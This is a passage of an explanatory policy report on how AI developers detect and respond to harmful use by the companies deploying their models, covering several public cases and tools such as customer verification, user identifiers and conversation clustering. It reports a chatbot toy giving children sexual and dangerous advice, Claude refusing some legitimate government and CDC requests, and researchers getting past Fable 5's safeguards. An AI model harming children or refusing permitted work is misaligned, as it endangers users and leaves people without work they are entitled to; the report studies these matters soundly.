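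The percentages don't carry over to AI. A device manufacturer makes the finished product and reports to the authority, so its closest counterpart is the software firm. The model's developer is more like a component supplier, and the FDA figures don't show how long such suppliers wait to hear about a problem. AI systems can record dates automatically, so missing dates should be easier to avoid. But a host can replace a faulty model before anyone has examined it, whereas a hospital can keep a faulty pump until the manufacturer collects it.

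A clear deadline and a single national database don't guarantee prompt reports, even for products that can kill people, so rules for AI would also have to deal with the time before the deadline starts. Including the missing dates could be an easy improvement. If every report stated when the harm began, when someone noticed it and when each company passed the report on, a developer could see where reports get stuck. It should then compare its intermediaries one by one, because an average would hide the few companies that cause most of the delay.

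## What have developers done when a deployer's use was questioned?

A developer that hears about a problem still has to get another company to change something. It can warn that company, require changes, restrict what the model will do, suspend access or refuse to renew the contract. Most such disputes probably stay private. In four disputes that became public, the outcome seems to have depended largely on which side could more easily do without the other.

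### FoloToy's Kumma bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a teddy bear that chats with children through a built-in speaker. In 2025 the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and customers could pick a different model on a web portal. FoloToy was the only company between OpenAI and the families who bought the bear.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys and published a report on 13 November 2025. According to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, the report described a bear that explained how to tie up a partner and, without prompting, brought up sexual role-play between parents and children. The bear also suggested where to find knives. The researchers conceded that children were unlikely to ask about "kink" or to follow up as an adult would, but they were surprised by how readily the bear continued.

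OpenAI apparently learned of this from PIRG or the press. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that it monitors every developer on its API and enforces its rules. The GPT-4o conversations passed through that API, so OpenAI could in principle have spotted them first, but it didn't claim that it had.

OpenAI then acted within a day, suspending FoloToy's access by 14 November for breaking its policies on minors. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that FoloToy, which had at first promised to withdraw only one toy, Kumma, now stopped selling all its toys and announced a company-wide safety audit.

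The audit lasted a week, and FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the models on the toymaker's portal, so OpenAI had apparently restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered his request for confirmation, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI set any conditions. The main change seems to have been the replacement of GPT-4o with a newer model.

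Landymore also attributes the advice about knives, pills and matches to tests in which the bear ran on a model from Mistral, a different developer, so OpenAI's suspension could not have stopped that advice. FoloToy could stop selling the bear whichever model it used, but that did not affect bears that families already owned. A suspension should work better for those bears, at least where the family had chosen one of OpenAI's models.

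### Claude at the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through Palantir, a software firm, since November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 Anthropic also signed a direct agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

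In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether the military had accessed it through Palantir. Nobody reported a malfunction. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over whether Anthropic had asked about the raid.

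In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part in an operation, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic flatly denied this. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

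Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave an account similar to the official's in a sworn declaration in March. He said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to one of the department's software vendors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) examines this claim without naming Palantir or the raid, though the description fits both. The court found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department he had no objection to it.

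The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The executive could have asked a technical question that sounded like a moral one after Palantir relayed it to the Pentagon. No record of the conversation has been published, so nobody outside these organisations can tell whether this happened.

An unnamed source also told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case, but didn't explain why. Anthropic can't have based that confidence on the military's prompts, because the court treats it as undisputed that the company can't see them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores either. Anthropic presumably relied on what the department and its partners said, and asking a partner would have been one of the few ways to learn more.

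Anthropic took no action over the raid. The dispute moved on to Anthropic's contract with the department, whose terms they had been discussing since autumn 2025. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

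Anthropic refused. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formalised the supply chain designation in early March under two laws.

Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation made under a law about "adversaries" who might sabotage a system. It held that open disagreement over contract terms isn't sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers any person able to disrupt or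 manipulate the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains, and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government can still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse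 predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government.

### Should a supplier be able to question an operation?

The Pentagon has a serious objection to suppliers having a say in how it uses their products. The official who spoke to Axios said there was a considerable grey area around Anthropic's two bans, and that it was unworkable for the military to negotiate each use or have Claude unexpectedly refuse a task. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. An officer may not have time to call during an operation, and might reasonably prefer a less capable model that doesn't require a call.

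AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should set the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't keep a veto over lawful operations. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

The appeals court's majority accepted a version of this argument. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could change its behaviour in a later version. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

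Anthropic bases its case on what it knows about the model. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so banning only unlawful uses might not prevent them. He denied second-guessing how the military conducts its operations. Both of Anthropic's bans had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

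Some of the Pentagon's fears also had little technical basis. Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version and decide when to install it. But testing may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances, so a commander could reasonably worry about the next version.

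The Pentagon could solve its problem with the contract terms by buying from another supplier. The California court ruled against the Pentagon but agreed that it was free to do so. The objection to a supplier merely asking questions is harder to accept, because a developer that can neither see how a customer uses its model nor ask about it cannot find out whether the customer is following its terms.

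Still, informally asking another company about a secret raid is a poor way to check compliance. The question could spread sensitive information, and the person who answers may not know the facts or be allowed to share them. It would have been better to agree beforehand on who at Anthropic could ask, whom they could ask and what kinds of use they could ask about. The department could then have confirmed that it complied with the two bans without describing the operation.

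### AI Dungeon and the Dean Phillips bot

An older case shows what OpenAI did when its customer was a small company. AI Dungeon is a text game in which players write a story with a language model. In 2021 its maker, Latitude, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3. That spring, according to *Wired*, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude added a filter and began to review flagged stories by hand. The filter also blocked harmless text, and many players were angry that staff might read their private stories. Latitude later began to offer models from other suppliers.

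In January 2024, a start-up called Delphi used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president. Delphi built it for a political group that supported him, so two organizations stood between OpenAI and the voters. OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning and the impersonation of people without their consent. The *Washington Post* asked about the bot and reported on it, and OpenAI suspended Delphi's account soon afterwards. The group had already asked Delphi to switch to open-source models, but Delphi took the bot offline after the suspension, a few days before the New Hampshire primary.

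The developer's own monitoring found the problem in only one of the four cases, AI Dungeon. A consumer group and a newspaper found two of the others by trying a public product or asking about it. Outsiders are unlikely to find problems this way in an employer's recruitment assistant, because only the employer's staff can log in.

### Which measures work, and when

A developer's options depend on how the deployer gets the model.

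| How the deployer gets the model | Can the developer restrict what it does? | Can it suspend access? | Can it withhold the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | Yes, at any time | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Contract with a cloud host | Through the model's training; other filters may depend on the host | Usually only through the host | Yes, but probably for all the host's customers |
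| Isolated network | Only before delivery | No | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Only before release, and others can undo it | No | Only by not publishing it |

A *warning* takes little effort or time, and works best on a deployer that didn't know about the problem. The employer in the recruitment case probably doesn't want to break discrimination law, so it might stop using the assistant once it learned of the career breaks. But in the third chain, the warning would have to pass through the host and the software firm first.

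*Required changes* can fix the fault without taking the product away from people who use it properly. They work best if the developer can check the result. OpenAI ran the model behind AI Dungeon, so it could see whether the forbidden stories had stopped. With FoloToy, it could look at new conversations on its own models but not those on Mistral's.

Requirements also need to be precise. If OpenAI tells a company only to "take action" against a type of content, the company may protect itself by blocking far too much, as Latitude's filter did. The vague instruction then harms the company's users, who may leave for a product without the filter.

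*Limits on use* can be terms in a contract or refusals built into the model. Anthropic's two bans at the Pentagon were only contract terms, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. A built-in refusal doesn't need a host or software firm to enforce it, but it also applies to legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with other companies and the government to fix this.

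Built-in limits can also count against the developer, as they did in the appeals court. A developer could reduce customers' concern by telling them in advance what a model will refuse and letting them test it, although this won't satisfy a customer that wants no restrictions.

*Suspension* is fast and needs no cooperation if the deployer has an account with the developer. It stopped the Phillips bot within days. But it cuts off the whole account, so if the developer suspends the software firm over one employer, every other employer that uses the assistant loses it too. That might be right if the fault is in the product, but it seems excessive if one employer chose a discriminatory setting. The developer might then hesitate to suspend anybody, particularly if the software firm spends a lot on its models.

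When a host holds the contract, the developer needs the host to suspend a customer. The host may want more evidence than the developer has, and it loses revenue if it agrees. The developer could threaten to withdraw its model from the host, but withdrawing it would cut off thousands of customers to stop one. An agreement requiring the host to suspend named accounts on request would help, but only if the developer can identify those accounts.

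*Refusal to renew* is the slowest measure, and it may be the only one available on an isolated network. If Anthropic had wanted to stop the Pentagon's use of Claude, it could have refused to supply new versions, but the installed version would have kept working. The delay gives a customer such as a hospital time to switch while it keeps treating patients, but it also prolongs any harm the developer is trying to stop.

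### Switching to another model

A developer's threat to cut off access works only if switching to another model would cost the deployer more than complying. Suppose it would cost the software firm €50,000 to change its assistant as the developer demands, and €30,000 to test and install another company's model. The firm will switch, and the assistant may go on rejecting the same applicants. If switching cost €200,000, the firm would comply. The developer must also be willing to carry out the threat and lose the firm's business.

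Switching models can be as easy as picking another one on FoloToy's portal, but it was harder for the Pentagon. An official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies' models were behind in specialised government work. The department still gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* describes OpenAI's model being phased in as its replacement. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

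Switching is therefore less of a problem when developers enforce the same rules. Most of them forbid sexual content about children, so a company that one developer suspends for it should have trouble finding another. They disagree much more about military use. Even where developers agree, a deployer can use downloaded weights instead, as the Phillips group had in mind when it asked for open-source models. Those models may be less capable, but a chatbot that repeats a candidate's positions doesn't need the most capable one.

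A switch may also solve the original problem. FoloToy's move to GPT-5.1 could have made the bear safer, and the software firm's next model might treat career breaks fairly. But the previous developer will probably never find out, because it no longer receives traffic from the product. If that developer suspended a deployer over a fault in its own model, it may also lose the information it needs to fix the fault for other customers.

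### When the customer is larger than the supplier

FoloToy depended on OpenAI more than the reverse. The Pentagon, however, could hurt Anthropic far beyond the value of their contract, because many other companies also work for the government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

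Anthropic made these estimates itself, for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), when the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that Anthropic might even have gained financially from its refusal. A company with a popular product may win customers by standing up to a government, but a smaller developer that depended on one large customer would find it much harder to refuse.

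The Pentagon also put pressure on Anthropic through defence contractors. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that they must now certify that they don't use Claude in their military work. This works like a flow-down clause in reverse, in that the final customer sets a term and the companies in between have to apply it to their supplier. In the recruitment case, a large employer could do the same to the developer by telling the software firm to change models or lose the contract. The developer might see only that activity on one of its accounts had stopped.

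## Which tools would let a developer see past its direct customer?

When activity on an account stops, the developer can't tell whether the software firm has closed, lost its largest customer or moved to another model. To learn more about who is behind the account, the developer can check who its customers are and make them check theirs, ask for a coded label on each request, have a model group conversations by topic, or sell its riskiest capabilities only to organisations it has approved. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic already do most of this, but mainly to stop people from building weapons or breaking into computers, which is a different kind of problem from an unfair CV score.

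### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI may ask for proof of identity before it lets a customer use certain models or features. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business gives its legal name, address and official documents, and describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI. OpenAI may check these against public registers and screen the business for risk. If OpenAI also wants to identify a person, that person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name.

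Anthropic asks for much the same proof of identity, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

If the software firm in the recruitment case truthfully says that it plans to score job applicants, the developer learns this without reading any prompts. But the firm might add the hiring product a year later. And when a cloud host sells the model, a check on the developer's direct customer only confirms the host's identity.

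A developer can reach further by requiring its customers to verify their own customers. The developer would verify the software firm, and their contract would require the firm to verify each employer, keep the records and hand them over if something went wrong. A flow-down clause would extend the duty to anyone who resold the product. The US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for rented computing power in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

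Under this arrangement the developer doesn't need to hold the names of the software firm's customers. This matters to the firm because its customer list is a trade secret and the developer might one day sell its own hiring product. The weakness is that the firm checks the customers and also earns money from those that pass.

A developer may know little about the people behind its accounts. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

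Verifying direct customers would not have solved this. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, such controls may also cover people who reach a model through an internal tool, a sales platform or an automated agent. An American firm that provides CV-sorting software could have been affected if just one of the recruiters using it was German. To keep the service running, the firm would have needed every recruiter's nationality, which is a lot of personal data to collect for such a tool.

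Anthropic has since adopted a privacy policy, effective 8 July, that lets it ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for identification. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the policy doesn't apply to business subscriptions, although Anthropic can ask a business to verify itself separately.

Checks also drive some customers away. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person cancelled their payments rather than hand over an ID, and another couldn't get the verification to work. A few complaints don't show how common these problems are, and the two companies' help pages give no figures on how much misuse the checks prevent. A verified customer can still lend out its account, as the unauthorised resellers of American models do.

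### A label for each end user

An *end-user identifier* tells the developer which requests come from the same person, but not who that person is. OpenAI calls it a safety identifier. Based on OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it would work like this if the software firm bought the model directly:

1. The firm turns each recruiter's email address or internal ID into a code. It uses a *hash*, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. One recruiter becomes, say, 7f3a.
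2. It attaches 7f3a to every request that this recruiter makes through the assistant.
3. OpenAI's classifiers check the requests. If some look suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the recruiter has broken its rules, it blocks 7f3a. Later requests to the model with that code fail.
5. The firm looks up who 7f3a is and makes sure that the recruiter can't simply open another account.

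Without labels, OpenAI can act only against the firm. It emails a warning, and if the suspicious requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the firm's access to the model. If the firm serves 40 employers with 25 recruiters each, one recruiter who keeps asking about nerve agents could cause all 1,000 to lose their assistant, whereas with labels only that recruiter would lose it. This gives the firm a good reason to send labels, although OpenAI only recommends them.

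OpenAI's rules for hacking are a little more lenient. *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions, with human review and warnings before OpenAI cuts off a single user. User labels also work for customers with zero data retention, so OpenAI can act against one user of a product whose conversations it doesn't store.

Blocking the wrong person can do lasting damage, because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier under the general safety checks. A recruiter for a chemicals company who asked detailed questions about a vacancy could permanently lose access to the assistant unless the software firm gave her a new identifier, which is also how a dishonest firm would get round a block.

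User labels can pass through an intermediary, though not always unchanged. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* shows how customers of its gateway, a service that forwards requests to several developers' models, can attach a label for OpenAI. OpenRouter runs a similar service, and its *User Tracking* explains that it mixes the label a software firm sends into a new hash and never forwards the original. The developer can still tell users apart, but to identify one, it would have to go through OpenRouter and then the software firm. If the firm sends no label, all its users share one identity, and one person's misuse can get them all blocked.

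The developer also has to trust that the labels are accurate. Suppose it acts after 20 suspicious requests under one label, and a recruiter sends 60. If the software firm spreads these evenly over six labels, none reaches the limit. The firm might do this to keep a paying customer, or by accident if its code creates a new label each time someone logs in. OpenAI has a partial defence because it can still cut off the whole organisation for repeated violations, so a firm that hides one bad user puts all its other users' access at risk.

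Hashed email addresses also pose a privacy problem. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the firm adds a secret value to the calculation. If two products hash the same address in the same way, the developer could also see that one person uses both. Random internal codes avoid this, but the firm has to keep and protect a lookup table.

Labels would help with the wrongful rejections only after somebody complained, because no classifier would flag a low score and each label identifies a recruiter, not an applicant. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says the labels let OpenAI give customers more actionable feedback about violations, and the same tracing could work for faults. The software firm could give the developer the codes of the affected recruiters, and the developer could pull out their requests, if it still had them. If applicants with career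 breaks got low scores under all 1,000 codes, the model or the firm's own instructions would be the likely cause. If it happened under only 25 codes, all belonging to one employer, that employer's settings would be the place to look. However, only the firm knows which codes belong to which employer.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn what large numbers of customers do with its models without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses these to group similar ones. A model gives each group a title and a description, and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, then checks the rest for private details.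 Staff might see a group called "score CVs against job descriptions" and how common it is, without seeing any of the CVs.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It may do worse on real conversations, which wander more. That accuracy is reassuring for common topics but much less so for rare ones. If software put 6% of a million conversations in the wrong group, those 60,000 mistakes could easily hide a topic that came up in only 1,000 of them.

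Clio can still find things that nobody would see in a single conversation. Anthropic reported using it to uncover a network of accounts that produced spam to influence search results, although each conversation looked harmless. Anthropic has also applied the method to business customers, analysing a million records from its API for the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). It found that 77% showed businesses handing tasks over to Claude rather than working through them with it. A developer could use a similar figure for hiring to learn whether its model mostly advised recruiters or mostly worked alone.

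Grouping works from the conversations themselves, so it can show what happens beyond the software firm without the firm's help. But only a company that holds the text can do it. On Amazon's Bedrock that is AWS, if anyone, so the host would have to group the conversations and send the results to the developer. Stein and Dunlop mention a precedent from another industry, in which the UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers and publishes it for economic research. A host could similarly publish counts, such as the number of requests that involve hiring.

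The privacy rule requiring a minimum number of users per group makes sense when each account belongs to one person, but it causes problems in a chain of companies. The software firm may send a million requests through a single account, and a system that counts accounts would discard them all as too small a group to show. If the developer relaxed the rule, the group would describe one company's business, and the developer's staff could learn how fast the firm was growing and which features its customers used most. A developer that sells its own products could use this information to compete with the firm.

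Stein and Dunlop also raise the objection that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, particularly where governments are becoming more authoritarian. They mention the narrower option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would probably include hiring.

Topic groups would not reveal the recruitment fault, because fair and unfair scores both belong under "score CVs against job descriptions", as do all 9,200 wrongful rejections in the earlier example. The developer could instead ask the model, for each conversation, whether the CV contains a career break and what score it got. If CVs with a break averaged 58 and those without averaged 71, the developer would have a reason to investigate but not proof, because the applicants might also differ in experience. This method is better for testing a suspicion than for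 discovering a fault, since somebody would have to suspect career breaks before asking about them. It still can't show whom the employer turned away.

### Selling the riskiest capabilities directly

A developer can also avoid the problem of distant users by giving a model to fewer users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among them, along with roughly 40 more that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that vetted security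 teams and life scientists can apply to use.

In June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to everybody else. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, so Anthropic restricts the dangerous function rather than the whole model. An employer could use Fable 5 to sort CVs without anyone's approval.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue makes some general models refuse verified defenders less often. Daybreak Red adds models specialised in hacking, and the most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company gets access. The company fills in a form, and Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks and names the approved models and the approved workspace or project. The company must switch on access for particular staff or projects. For GPT-6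 Cyber, it must also, by default, list the network addresses from which its requests will come.

These checks apply even when a customer buys through a cloud host. A company that buys Daybreak through Bedrock still needs OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI knows who the customer is even though AWS runs the model. A developer can therefore insist on knowing a host's customers, at least for products that few people need.

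OpenAI then tries to end the chain there by forbidding approved customers to resell Daybreak access, build it into products for others or pass outside requests through it. The recruitment assistant could not exist under such a rule, because its purpose is to offer another company's model to employers.

Still, many organisations can't run such tools themselves, so OpenAI has made an exception for partners. They can build approved capabilities into a product with limited functions, or have trained staff use the model on a customer's behalf. According to Pipeline, a trade publication, only the partner has access to the model, and safeguards can include identity checks, logs and a defined scope for each test. The customer receives a list of weaknesses in its own systems but can't use the model to find weaknesses in anyone else's. However, OpenAI again relies on an intermediary, this time to confirm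 that the customer owns the systems it wants tested.

Restricting a function is also only as reliable as the safeguards around it. The June export order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests from customers outside the approved group.

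The most serious objection to selective access is the power it gives developers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it lets the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small hospital may need them as much as a bank does, but have nobody to complete the application. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the choices are fair. When OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group in September, it said the group included the US government but declined to name the other members. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it earns money from the same market in which it chooses who gets access.

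Governments can use the same control. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop, describes the general trade-off. When one company fills several roles in a chain, it may be easier to hold someone accountable, but outsiders see less and control is more centralised.

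Direct sales would help more with the recruitment fault than any label would, because the employer would know whose model it used and could report the fault directly to the developer. At the forwarding rate assumed earlier, this would roughly double the chance that a report reaches the developer in the fourth chain. However, with 100 software firms that each serve 40 employers, the developer would have to approve 4,000 employers instead of 100 firms, and the employers would lose the specialists who built the product. Direct sales may still be reasonable for a model that can attack a power grid, but not for one that ranks CVs.

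### Applying the tools to the wrongful rejections

| Tool | How far the developer can see | What it adds in the recruitment case | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer verification | The direct customer; the employer if each company checks the next | A way to find and contact the employer | The scores and the rejections | Personal data, and the software firm's customer list |
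| End-user identifier | Individual recruiters, as codes | Which requests belong together, once someone complains | The applicant; the employer, unless the firm reveals it | Tracking of staff, and false labels |
| Aggregate usage analysis | The content of requests, where someone holds the text | A test of whether CVs with career breaks score lower | Rare faults, faults nobody suspects, and what happened to applicants | Insight into the firm's business |
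| Restricted direct access | The employer, as a direct customer | A short route for the employer's report | Faults the employer doesn't notice | Thousands of approvals, and more power for the developer |

For a fault like this one, a better label would probably be the easiest improvement. The software firm could include separate codes for the employer and the recruiter in each label. The developer could then see at once whether a problem was confined to one employer, without learning the employer's name. But a service like OpenRouter would have to forward the two codes separately, because the developer couldn't tell them apart if they were hashed together.

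## How can a developer check that a report is true?

Even with better labels, the developer depends on the software firm to report faults, and the firm has good reasons not to. If it reports one, it could lose access to the model, drive away customers or help rejected applicants to sue. If it reports nothing, the developer can't tell whether the assistant works well or the firm is hiding a fault.

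Suppose 100 software firms build on a developer's model, and 20 of them sell a product with a serious fault. If 30% of those 20 firms report it, 94 firms stay silent, and 14 of them (15%) have a faulty product. The developer has learned very little from the silence, since 20% of all the firms have a faulty product. If 90% report it, only 2 of the 82 silent firms (2.4%) have a faulty product.

Suppose reporting a fault would cost a firm €100,000, and getting caught hiding it would cost €1 million. If the firm cared only about money, it would stay silent whenever it thought its chance of getting caught was below 10%. If the developer protected firms that report, reducing the cost of a report to €20,000, the firm would stay silent only if it thought that chance was below 2%. The developer can also raise the chance of catching the firm by checking more often.

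A firm can also hide a fault through the way it describes the problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches even when the encryption key had been stolen along with the data. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Similarly, the software firm might call the wrongful rejections "a calibration issue" and conclude that its contract doesn't require a report.

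### Protecting companies that report early

The best-known protection for people who report comes from American aviation. Airline staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had.

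Many such reports concern *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't. These are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that the paper cites, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A near miss is also safer to report, because no victim can sue.

The American railway regulator copied the system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. AI companies may be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and their products cause harm in many industries rather than one. Labour unions help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none.

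A developer could offer a simple version of this protection by contract, such as a promise not to suspend a firm that reports a fault within five days of finding it and stops the harm. Without the time limit, a firm could wait to report until it was about to get caught. But the promise would protect only the firm's access to the model, since the developer can't stop employers from leaving or applicants from suing.

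A law could keep the reports out of court. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of the doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. But rejected applicants might then lose the evidence they need. A narrower rule could protect the report but leave the CVs and scores available to the court.

Anonymity also makes a report harder to verify. If the developer doesn't know which firm sent the report, it can't look up that firm's requests. It can still try to reproduce the fault with invented CVs if the report describes the fault precisely.

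### Comparing reports with traffic records

A developer that runs its own model can compare the software firm's report with the requests the firm sends to the model. If the firm says it switched the assistant off on 7 March, the requests should stop that day. If the firm reports that the fault affected 300 CVs, but the developer finds 40,000 CVs with career breaks and unusually low scores in its records, someone has miscounted or is hiding something.

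The developer can also look for firms that report suspiciously few faults. Suppose its customers send an average of five fault reports per million requests. A firm with 200,000 requests should send about one, but even an honest firm of that size has a 37% chance of sending none. A firm with two million requests should send about ten, and an honest one would send none only about once in 22,000 cases. These figures assume that faults occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, which they won't. A firm may also send few reports because its product is better or its customers never complain. So the developer should treat missing reports as a reason to look more closely, and it can't conclude much when a small firm sends none.

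Traffic records have the gaps described earlier. The developer may not have the content of the requests, and it can't see whom the employer turned away. A firm that uses several companies' models can also move some of its requests to another company's model, so a drop in traffic doesn't prove that the firm switched the product off.

Both sides may also refuse to share the data needed for the comparison. The software firm won't want to reveal its customers, and the developer may not be allowed to reveal other firms' data. The trusted third party that Schnurr recommends for sensitive material could receive the software firm's complaint records and the developer's traffic figures, and tell each side only whether the two sets of data match.

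### Testing the product as a customer

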